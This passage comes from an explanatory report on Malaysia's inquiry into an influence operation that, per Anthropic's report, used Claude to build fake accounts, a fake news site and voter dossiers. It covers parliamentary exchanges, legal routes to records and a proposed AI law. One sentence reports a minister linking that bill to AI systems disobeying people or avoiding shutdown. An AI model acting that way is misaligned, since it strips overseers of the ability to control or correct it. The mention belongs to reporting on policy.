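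Vila Camino also described the inquiry as a parliamentary investigation. MPs had put questions to the government, but the MCMC was conducting the inquiry. A parliamentary inquiry would have been further removed from the ministry that supervises the MCMC.

Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026) quoted the ministry's summary of the allegations, which said Anthropic had alleged that a foreign actor used Claude to develop a targeting system, a network of fake social media accounts, fake news websites and related components. The quoted passage does not mention the views for the prime minister or the proposed contract with the MCMC, the two details most awkward for the government.

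Calling the actor "foreign" is accurate in that Anthropic linked the platform to a company in Istanbul, but that company could have had a Malaysian client. An investigation into foreign interference might concentrate on who built the platform, when many Malaysians would be more interested in who wanted to use it. Neow had allowed for this possibility in September by asking for the network's backers, "domestic or foreign".

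The ministry promised to watch more closely for misuse of AI, to cooperate more with technology suppliers and platforms, and to take appropriate action once the MCMC had its information. It also mentioned an AI governance bill that the Digital Ministry was drafting. Kiandee did not learn from these statements what the commission had found since September.

### The exchange of 23 November

Wan Saiful, the MP for Tasek Gelugor in Penang, raised the case again while the Dewan Rakyat was considering the 2027 budget. At the committee stage, MPs go through each ministry's spending, and a minister replies to their points. Teo, the deputy communications minister, replied for her ministry.

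Teo told the house that the MCMC had no new information because it had received no feedback from Anthropic, Morden reported. Wan Saiful pressed her for an update and asked when the investigation would end. She replied that she would have an answer for him only once something new happened.

Teo then told MPs that anyone with evidence of AI manipulation involving the prime minister's social media accounts should bring it to Parliament or the MCMC, according to The Star's *Report AI political manipulation, Teo tells MPs* (2026). She said the government could investigate only if it had details and "cannot simply pluck evidence from the air".

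MPs were unlikely to have much information to offer. Like anyone else, they can see the prime minister's posts, but not which connections produced the views or who paid for them. X and the operators are much more likely to have that information, and Anthropic may have some of it.

The answer also had a precedent. Before the 2018 general election, thousands of bots attacked Pakatan Harapan, the alliance that included Teo's party. The BN government's communications minister said that regulators would look into the matter if they received complaints. Eight years later, Teo's party was in government, and she also asked others to provide the evidence.

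### When the MCMC asked, and whether Anthropic replied

The request must have gone out before 23 November, when Teo told Parliament that the MCMC was waiting for a response. It had probably been sent by 4 November, when Fahmi said the commission was seeking information, although he could have said that while the letter was still being drafted.

The date of the MCMC's request affects how responsible each side looks for the delay. If the MCMC wrote on 12 September, Anthropic had gone about ten weeks without answering when Teo spoke. If it wrote on 3 November, Anthropic had had less than three weeks, and most of the delay came from the MCMC waiting to ask. Teo could have settled this by giving the date, without revealing anything sensitive about the investigation.

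The wording of the request is equally unclear. The ministry said its purpose was to find out who was behind the operation and who was responsible. The request could be a list of precise questions about BBS, the contract and the prime minister's account, or a general letter asking Anthropic to explain its report. A general letter is easier to put off, and a company may not know which department should deal with it.

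The claim that Anthropic has not answered comes from the Malaysian government. Anthropic may have ignored the request completely. It may also have acknowledged the request without providing any information, or asked for a formal legal demand, and the ministry may not have counted this as an answer. Anthropic does not seem to have commented publicly on the request. By early December there was no public sign of a reply, and Teo's statement of 23 November was the latest official account.

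Anthropic may have legal reasons not to hand over a customer's records, but it could clear up some points without them. It could say whether "pursued a contract" meant that the operators had approached the MCMC or had only drafted a proposal. It could also say whether it had evidence that a client had ordered the million views, without naming the client. Anthropic published short, damaging references to a public body and a sitting prime minister, so it is reasonable for Malaysia to ask the company to explain them. An explanation would also help the MCMC and Anwar if they have nothing to hide.

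Anthropic might still hesitate to write privately to the MCMC, because the regulator is named in the case. A detailed exchange about the operators' dealings with the MCMC could show its officials what the company knows. If an official had encouraged the operators, that would give the official time to prepare an explanation or remove records. There is no evidence that this happened, but investigators normally avoid giving one organisation's account to another named in the same case. Anthropic could reduce the risk by publishing its clarification.

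### Waiting, and the regulator's interest in the result

One complaint about the MCMC's inquiry is that the commission waited for Anthropic instead of investigating. A separate complaint is that the commission should not have been in charge, because it had an interest in the result.

Wan Saiful's questions supported the complaint about the delay, since the government had given the same answer twice in twelve days. Morden wrote that the lack of progress raised questions about whether the authorities could investigate such operations and establish who was behind them. Neow had made a similar point in September, before there had been much delay, when he criticised the government for reacting only to what others discovered.

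Teo's answer is partly right. The MCMC cannot identify the holder of a Claude account from a fake profile on X, and it would be irresponsible to accuse a person or party based on Anthropic's short report. Public evidence may never be enough to establish who paid for the platform.

But her argument only works if the details must come before the investigation, and investigators usually have to find them. In September the MCMC already had the name of a company, the name of a news site and a list of technical traces, which was more than the MPs had.

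The complaint about independence is that the commission would embarrass the ministers it reports to if it found that someone in the government had used the platform, and would embarrass itself if it found that its own officials had met the vendor.

The MCMC's interest in the result does not prove that it delayed on purpose. An innocent regulator would also have wanted to deny the allegation quickly, and a foreign company can be slow to answer anybody. Outsiders would see much the same thing in either case: a prompt denial, a request abroad and a long wait. The commission could have made the innocent explanation more convincing by letting someone else check its records, such as an outside auditor or a cross-party committee of MPs.

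The MCMC opened an inquiry, but the government does not seem to have announced the impartial investigation that Azalina called for.

### Working without Anthropic's answer

The MCMC could have started by searching its own files for BBS and its owners, which would have taken days. If it had found nothing, it could have published that result along with the names and dates it had searched for. If it had found an approach from the company, it would have had, without Anthropic's help, a contact name, probably an email address and a description of the product on offer.

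The commission also had the published indicators, and it is used to working with this kind of material. According to headlines in The Star, in August it described how scammers had moved their phishing links to newer messaging services, and it had resolved 560 cases of harmful content in 2025. It is unclear whether the commission examined the indicators.

The first step would have been to save the public evidence by making a dated copy of each account's profile and posts, and of every article on Malaysia Pulse. Operators can delete accounts and take down a website as soon as they learn that investigators have found them, and X may remove fake accounts for its own reasons. Saving copies needs no legal power and very little money.

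The commission could then have compared the accounts, as DFRLab did with the bots of 2018. Bulk data from X now costs much more than it did then, but a regulator could pay for it or check a sample by hand. If many of the accounts belonged to real Malaysians, that would cast serious doubt on Anthropic's description of the network.

Malaysian newspapers could have helped the commission investigate Malaysia Pulse. Claude's rewriting would hide the original wording, but an editor would probably recognise a story from the order of its facts, its quotations and the time of publication. If dozens of articles appeared on the site a few hours after similar ones in a real newspaper, under the names of journalists nobody could find, the commission could confirm that part of the allegation. It could also see which stories the operators had changed, and so what they wanted readers to believe.

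The million views would have been harder to find. X displays a view count on each post, so investigators could look for posts by the prime minister with far more views than usual but few likes or replies. If his posts normally get 50,000 views each, a million extra views on one post would stand out. Spread over 200 posts, the same million would add only 5,000 to each, which could easily fall within the normal variation between posts.

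X shows account holders statistics about their own posts that the public cannot see. Anwar's office could have shared these with an independent analyst without waiting for Anthropic or admitting any fault. A normal pattern would be useful evidence that any order for views had little effect, but it would not prove that nobody had ordered views, since the operators may never have delivered them.

The MCMC could also have written to BBS to ask whether it had filed the criminal complaint it promised in September, and whether its internal review had found any work for Malaysian clients. BBS could have refused to answer, but a refusal after its public promise would have been worth reporting to Parliament.

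These steps would probably not have answered the most important question, who the client was, because a client's name is more likely to appear in a contract or a bank transfer than on a fake profile. But they would have given the commission better questions to put to Anthropic and X, such as whether a particular server or email address in the published indicators also appeared in the operators' accounts. Hosting companies often delete connection logs after a few weeks or months, so they may already have been deleting records from the summer of 2026 while the MCMC waited for a reply.

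## What the law lets Malaysia obtain

The MCMC can legally demand information from almost anyone who holds it, but it has few ways to enforce a demand against a company in San Francisco. American law lets Anthropic voluntarily share some of what Malaysia wants. Malaysia would probably need an American search warrant to obtain the operators' conversations with Claude, and it would have to say what crime it was investigating to get one.

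### Offences the operators may have committed

The most obvious candidate is section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers improper use of networks. It applies to anyone who knowingly creates and transmits a false communication with intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass someone. The Parliament of Malaysia's *Communications and Multimedia (Amendment) Bill* (2024) added intent to commit fraud or dishonesty to that list and set the maximum penalty at a fine of RM500,000 and two years in prison. Under the bill, false content may include "fabrication of non-existent matters", but not satire, parody or obvious fiction. Most of the amendments took effect on 11 February 2025, according to AMCHAM's *Amendments to the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 Come into Force*.

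The false dossiers fit this offence best, provided the operators sent them to someone. Malaysia Pulse is a harder case because, although an invented journalist is a fabrication, a prosecutor would also have to prove that whoever ran the site meant to harass or defraud a person. A rewritten story about fuel subsidies does neither. Artificial views may not count as a false communication. Posts that stirred up racial hatred could fall under other parts of the section, because the amended section treats hate speech as grossly offensive, but Anthropic did not publish any such posts.

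The Election Offences Act 1954 can apply outside the official campaign period. Section 4A makes it an offence to promote hostility between races or classes in order to influence votes, whether "before, during or after an election", though the prosecution would still have to connect the act with an election. Another offence covers false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct. That would be difficult to apply to a general election that had not been called, but easier if the politician in the dossiers was standing in Johor or Negeri Sembilan.

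The election law appears to have no clause extending it to people abroad, so it would be more useful against a Malaysian client than against a vendor in Istanbul. Section 4A also covers people who act through someone else, as a client would.

The Personal Data Protection Act 2010 covers personal data processed in commercial transactions. That seems to include a company selling voter profiles, but probably not a party using its own copy of the electoral roll. The Act gives extra protection to data about religious beliefs and political opinions, but not to data about race. It generally doesn't apply to data processed entirely outside Malaysia unless someone intends to process it further in Malaysia, so it might not cover the operators if they did everything on Turkish servers. A supplier in Malaysia would be easier to pursue, because section 130 prohibits disclosing or selling personal data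 without the consent of the organisation that holds it.

The Election Commission sells the electoral roll under the 2002 registration regulations, without asking each voter for consent. The data protection law exempts the federal and state governments, and the exemption probably covers the commission, so a sale could be lawful even if the buyer later broke the law. Any conditions the commission attached to the sale would help establish whether the buyer was allowed to profile voters for a client.

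### The MCMC's power to demand information

Under section 68 of the *Communications and Multimedia Act 1998*, the MCMC must investigate if it has grounds to believe that someone has committed an offence under the Act, or if the minister directs it to. An MP can also file a written complaint under section 69, naming the person complained about, but the MCMC may decide not to pursue it.

Section 73 gives the MCMC its main power to obtain information. The MCMC can demand documents from "any person" if it has reason to believe they are relevant to its functions, and it can require a company to send an officer to give evidence at a private hearing. Demands must be in writing and allow a reasonable time to answer. Ignoring one used to carry a maximum penalty of RM20,000 and six months in prison. The amendment bill raised this to RM1 million and ten years, plus RM100,000 for each day the offence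 continues after conviction.

Section 73 covers only information relevant to the MCMC's functions, so Anthropic's lawyers could cite the commission's own statement of 11 September to argue that the information requested is not relevant to them. The MCMC would have a good reply, since investigating false communications is plainly part of its job and it presumably meant only that manipulating voters was not.

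It is more debatable whether the power reaches Anthropic. The 1998 Act applies inside and outside Malaysia, and section 4 expressly includes people abroad who hold a Malaysian licence or provide relevant services "in a place within Malaysia". The Act's definition of an applications service is broad enough to cover most things people use over a network. The MCMC could argue that Anthropic provides such a service because Malaysians can use Claude. Anthropic could reply that a model running on foreign servers is not a service provided in Malaysia, and that the banned account had nothing to do with its Malaysian customers.

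The MCMC has already treated one American AI company as subject to Malaysian law. On 3 and 8 January 2026, it sent notices to X Corp and xAI, the developer of the AI model Grok, after people used Grok to make sexualised images, including some of women and minors. It cited section 233 and demanded better safeguards, according to TechNode Global (2026). The MCMC considered the companies' replies "insufficient to prevent harm or ensure legal compliance", according to Fortune (2026), and restricted access to Grok from 11 January. Two days later, it said it had appointed solicitors to take the companies to court. It argued that the companies could be liable even though users had generated the images, according to The Star's *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos* (2026).

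The MCMC blocked Grok eight days after its first notice, so it can move quickly against a foreign company. But threatening Anthropic with a block would make less sense. Blocking Grok directly reduced the harm because Grok was producing the images, whereas blocking Claude would cut off Malaysian customers without giving Malaysia any records from the banned account.

American courts don't generally enforce another country's criminal penalties, so a Malaysian fine would matter mainly if Anthropic had staff, assets or a lot of business in Malaysia. A formal demand could still help by putting the MCMC's questions and deadline on record. A company can also more easily justify disclosing a customer's details in response to a legal demand than to a letter asking for clarification. The government does not seem to have said whether the MCMC used section 73.

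The power is much stronger inside Malaysia. The MCMC could demand contracts from a local marketing agency or question a party official. Section 73 also covers public bodies, so the MCMC could ask the Election Commission who had bought the electoral roll.

The type of inquiry affects how much the public learns. After an ordinary investigation, the MCMC may give the minister a report, and the minister decides whether to publish it. The MCMC can also hold a public inquiry into a matter of significant public interest. It must then accept submissions for at least 45 days and publish its findings within 30 days of finishing, though the amendments allow it to extend that deadline by another 30 days. It would have to leave out confidential material, but the minister could not withhold the findings.

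### Whether the Online Safety Act helps

The *Online Safety Act 2025* adds little in this case. It came into force on 1 January 2026 and places duties on licensed online services, such as reducing users' exposure to harmful content and handling their complaints. It does not regulate individual users, according to MCMC guidance summarised in the law firm Rahmat Lim's article *Online safety in Malaysia* (2026). The people running fake accounts therefore have no duties under it.

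The Online Safety Act is also harder to apply to foreign companies than the 1998 Act. It covers a company abroad only if the company both holds a Malaysian licence and provides a relevant service in Malaysia, while the 1998 Act requires only one of these.

Malaysia automatically treats messaging and social media services as licensed if they have at least eight million users in the country. In January 2026, Rahmat Lim wrote that lowering this threshold would probably make it cover X, which implies that X had too few users at the time. If nothing has changed, the Act's duties don't apply to Anthropic, whose model helped build the platform, or to X, which hosted the fake accounts.

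The Act would not clearly cover Claude even if Claude had enough users. The Act covers services through which users communicate with each other and services that provide content. People generally don't use Claude to communicate with each other, though its answers might count as content. Even then, Anthropic would need a licence for the Act to apply, and the automatic licensing system covers only messaging and social media.

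The MCMC has a separate power under section 32 to demand information from "any person", backed by fines of up to RM1 million. People who comply are protected from claims under any law or contract, although this Malaysian protection would not stop a customer from suing in California. The information must be relevant to the MCMC's work under this Act, which concerns listed types of harmful content. The list does not include deceiving voters as a separate category, but it does include posts that inflame hostility among the public, so some material on race or religion could qualify.

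### What Anthropic may volunteer under American law

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, protects email and other data that people store with service providers. A provider covered by the Act may not voluntarily disclose the contents of communications to anyone unless an exception applies, such as the consent of the sender or recipient. The provider may give other customer records to anyone except a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as an American federal, state or local body.

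Anthropic may therefore volunteer a customer's name and login times to the MCMC, although it generally could not volunteer them to the FBI. It doesn't have to disclose them, and its contracts or foreign privacy laws might restrict it from doing so.

It is uncertain whether the Act protects conversations with an AI model. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people and for companies that store or process data for others. Anthropic arguably belongs in the second group, because it processes customers' text on remote servers. But the protection is weaker if the provider is allowed to look at the material for purposes other than storing or processing it, and Anthropic examines conversations for misuse. Anthropic could also argue that it is the recipient of anything a user sends to Claude, and the Act lets recipients disclose what they receive.

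Anthropic has already publicly quoted the operators' marketing documents, so it evidently believed it could lawfully disclose some of their material. It might still refuse to release whole conversations, because a customer could sue if a court decided that the Act protected those conversations.

Some countries can avoid part of this problem. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the United States can make agreements that let trusted governments order communications directly from American companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but Malaysia does not appear to have one.

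### A request under the treaty

The United States and Malaysia have had a treaty on mutual legal assistance in criminal cases since 2009. It lets investigators in one country get evidence through the authorities of the other. A request for the operators' conversations would go through roughly these steps:

1. Malaysian investigators open a criminal investigation. They describe the suspected offence, the records they want and how those records would help.
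2. Malaysia's attorney general sends the request to the US Department of Justice, which checks it against the treaty and may ask for more detail. It can refuse a request that concerns a political offence or would harm important American interests.
3. An American prosecutor asks a federal court for a search warrant and serves it on Anthropic.
4. Anthropic gives the records to the American authorities, who send them to Malaysia, usually on condition that Malaysia uses them only for the case in the request.

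The court would need probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the account contains evidence of a crime. Malaysia could rely partly on Anthropic's published description of the account. Choosing the crime would be harder, because American law allows a search warrant in a foreign case only if the same conduct could bring more than a year in prison in the United States. The US constitution protects much false political speech, so a request about fake news could easily fail. Malaysia would have a better chance if it had evidence of hacked voter records or financial fraud.

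The ministry told Parliament that the MCMC would review Anthropic's information before deciding whether legal action was needed, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action* (2026). That order makes the best evidence harder to get, because the treaty is for criminal cases and Malaysia may need to open a criminal investigation before it can use it. It would not have to charge anyone first.

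In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfil requests of this kind. At that pace, the answer to a request sent in December 2026 would arrive around October 2027, after the date when Anwar expects the general election.

Malaysia could start by asking Anthropic to keep the records. American authorities can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days and can extend that period, but Anthropic could also preserve them voluntarily if Malaysia asked in writing. Malaysia's new power to order the preservation of communications data was still not in force in July 2025, according to the law firm Christopher & Lee Ong's update *Public Consultation Paper Issued on Proposed Regulatory Framework* (2025).

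The politician named in the dossiers may be able to seek evidence without the government's help. A person involved in a foreign lawsuit, or planning one, can ask an American federal court to order a company to provide evidence. Such an order could reveal the name on the account, although the Stored Communications Act does not let private litigants force a provider to hand over protected contents.

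Malaysia could ask Turkey for different evidence, such as BBS's contracts and bank statements. Malaysia's attorney general would send the request to the Turkish justice ministry, either under an applicable treaty or through diplomatic channels with a promise to help Turkey in similar cases. Turkish prosecutors would then gather the evidence under Turkish law. If BBS filed the criminal complaint it promised, prosecutors may already have a case open.

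### Sorting the records by legal route

The table lists four kinds of material Malaysia might want from Anthropic if it opened a criminal investigation into stolen voter records. It assumes that the Stored Communications Act covers Claude.

| Material | What it might contain | Could Anthropic volunteer it? | How Malaysia could compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | Name, email address, login times, network addresses | Yes | Treaty request, then a subpoena or court order |
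| Payment records | Card or bank account number, billing address | Yes | Treaty request, then a subpoena or court order |
| Conversations | Instructions to Claude, uploaded files, dossier drafts | Only under an exception | Treaty request, then a search warrant |
| Anthropic's own analysis | Reasons for linking the platform to BBS | Mostly, without protected contents | Treaty request, then a subpoena |

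If the account details included an email address at an Istanbul company and the payment records included a card from a Turkish bank, investigators could go through the Turkish authorities to ask the company who used the address and the bank who held the card. They would then know who had paid Anthropic, but they might still not know who had paid the operators, because a client would have no reason to use the same card.

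The conversations are more likely to name the client, perhaps in an instruction to prepare a report for a particular office. They might also contain a few rows of the voter data, which could help date the copy and trace its source. They are the hardest material for the MCMC to get.

Malaysia could obtain Anthropic's analysis most quickly, because the Stored Communications Act does not prevent a company from explaining its own conclusions in general terms. Anthropic might want to withhold details of how it detects misuse, and it would have to be careful with passages that quoted the operators. Malaysia could ask for Anthropic's explanation and the account details now, while it prepared a treaty request for the rest.

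### The AI Governance Bill

Malaysia was still drafting a general law on AI in late 2026. On 10 September, the day Anthropic published its report, Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo said he expected to table the AI Governance Bill that quarter or, at the latest, in the first quarter of 2027 (The Star, *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027*, 2026). By 5 October, the expected date was early 2027 (The Star, *Gobind*, 2026). The bill would still have to pass both houses and receive royal assent, and it might not take effect before the general election.

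The bill would regulate AI systems and the companies that develop or deploy them, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). Gobind has described it as a preventive layer on top of existing laws, meant to curb abuses such as deepfakes, in The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). High-risk systems would face stricter testing and human oversight. Developers of chatbots for children would have to assess risks regularly and filter harmful content, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026). In late October, Gobind linked the bill to the danger that AI systems could disobey people or avoid being switched off, as Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reported.

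The part most relevant to the Anthropic case is a mechanism for reporting AI incidents. Gobind told Parliament on 24 November that it would help the government analyse patterns of risk and improve safeguards, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). He also spoke of mandatory responses in high-risk areas, gave the example of children becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, and named the ministries responsible for health and for women, family and community development. Xinhua did not report any mention of elections.

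The published aims leave open whether Anthropic would have had to report the Malaysian account. A company might have to report its own discoveries, or the mechanism might mainly collect complaints from users. "Incident" might also mean only a malfunction, which could exclude this case because Claude was working more or less as designed when it wrote software for a dishonest customer.

It is also unclear whether the bill would require foreign AI companies to answer a regulator's questions. It could require them to appoint a local representative, which would at least give the MCMC someone to contact, but the government has not announced such a rule. The government is also setting up an AI Safety Institute to research and test AI risks and develop standards. The institute would add technical expertise, but not necessarily the power to obtain a customer's records. Even if Malaysian law required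 a company to disclose contents, the American restrictions on disclosing them would still apply.

### Whether companies should have to report misuse

The Malaysian case is a good argument for a reporting duty. Anthropic alone decided what to tell Malaysians and when, and it published its report after Johor and Negeri Sembilan had voted. If it had banned the account before either election, an early report could have given the authorities time to warn the politician in the dossiers. A standard form could also have required the date of the ban and the evidence for attribution, which Anthropic left out. Companies that publish nothing about misuse would also have to report it.

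Defining what AI companies must report would be difficult. American online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, and investigators can usually recognise it on sight. A voter-targeting system is harder to judge because it may belong to a legitimate campaign. California's 2025 AI safety law avoids this problem by limiting reports to very serious events, such as a developer losing control of a model and causing death or injury, but a rule that narrow would not cover fake accounts on X.

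A broad rule would threaten privacy, because people give AI models medical questions, legal drafts and business secrets. If companies faced large fines for missing an influence operation, they would have reason to examine more conversations and report doubtful cases. Some of the people they reported would be journalists studying propaganda or consultants doing lawful work for a party.

A government could also use those reports politically, for example to learn how an opposition party was planning its campaign. In the Malaysian case, the obvious recipient would have been the MCMC, even though it had its own interest in the result.

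Malaysians have reason to worry about this. A clause in the 1998 Act states that nothing in the Act permits censorship of the internet, but in 2018 a court convicted the graphic artist Fahmi Reza under section 233 for depicting Najib, then prime minister, as a clown. Two free-expression groups, ARTICLE 19 and the Centre for Independent Journalism, warned in their *Press Statement on the Online Safety Bill 2024* (2024) that the bill had "strong potential to undermine freedom of expression". They accepted that platforms should be accountable for harm, and they were not discussing the AI bill. But access to private conversations would be more intrusive than removing public posts.

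A narrower duty could reduce these risks by requiring a company to report an operation's methods, targets and known reach to a body independent of the ministry, and to warn the people targeted, without naming the customer. Investigators who wanted the name would have to ask a judge. In this case, the politician could have prepared a response without the MCMC seeing anyone's conversations.

The penalties would also need care. Malaysia's request came after Anthropic looked for misuse and published what it found. If companies learn that publishing leads to demands backed by ten-year prison terms, some may prefer to ban accounts quietly. A reporting duty would make that illegal, but companies could still avoid having anything to report by not looking for influence operations.
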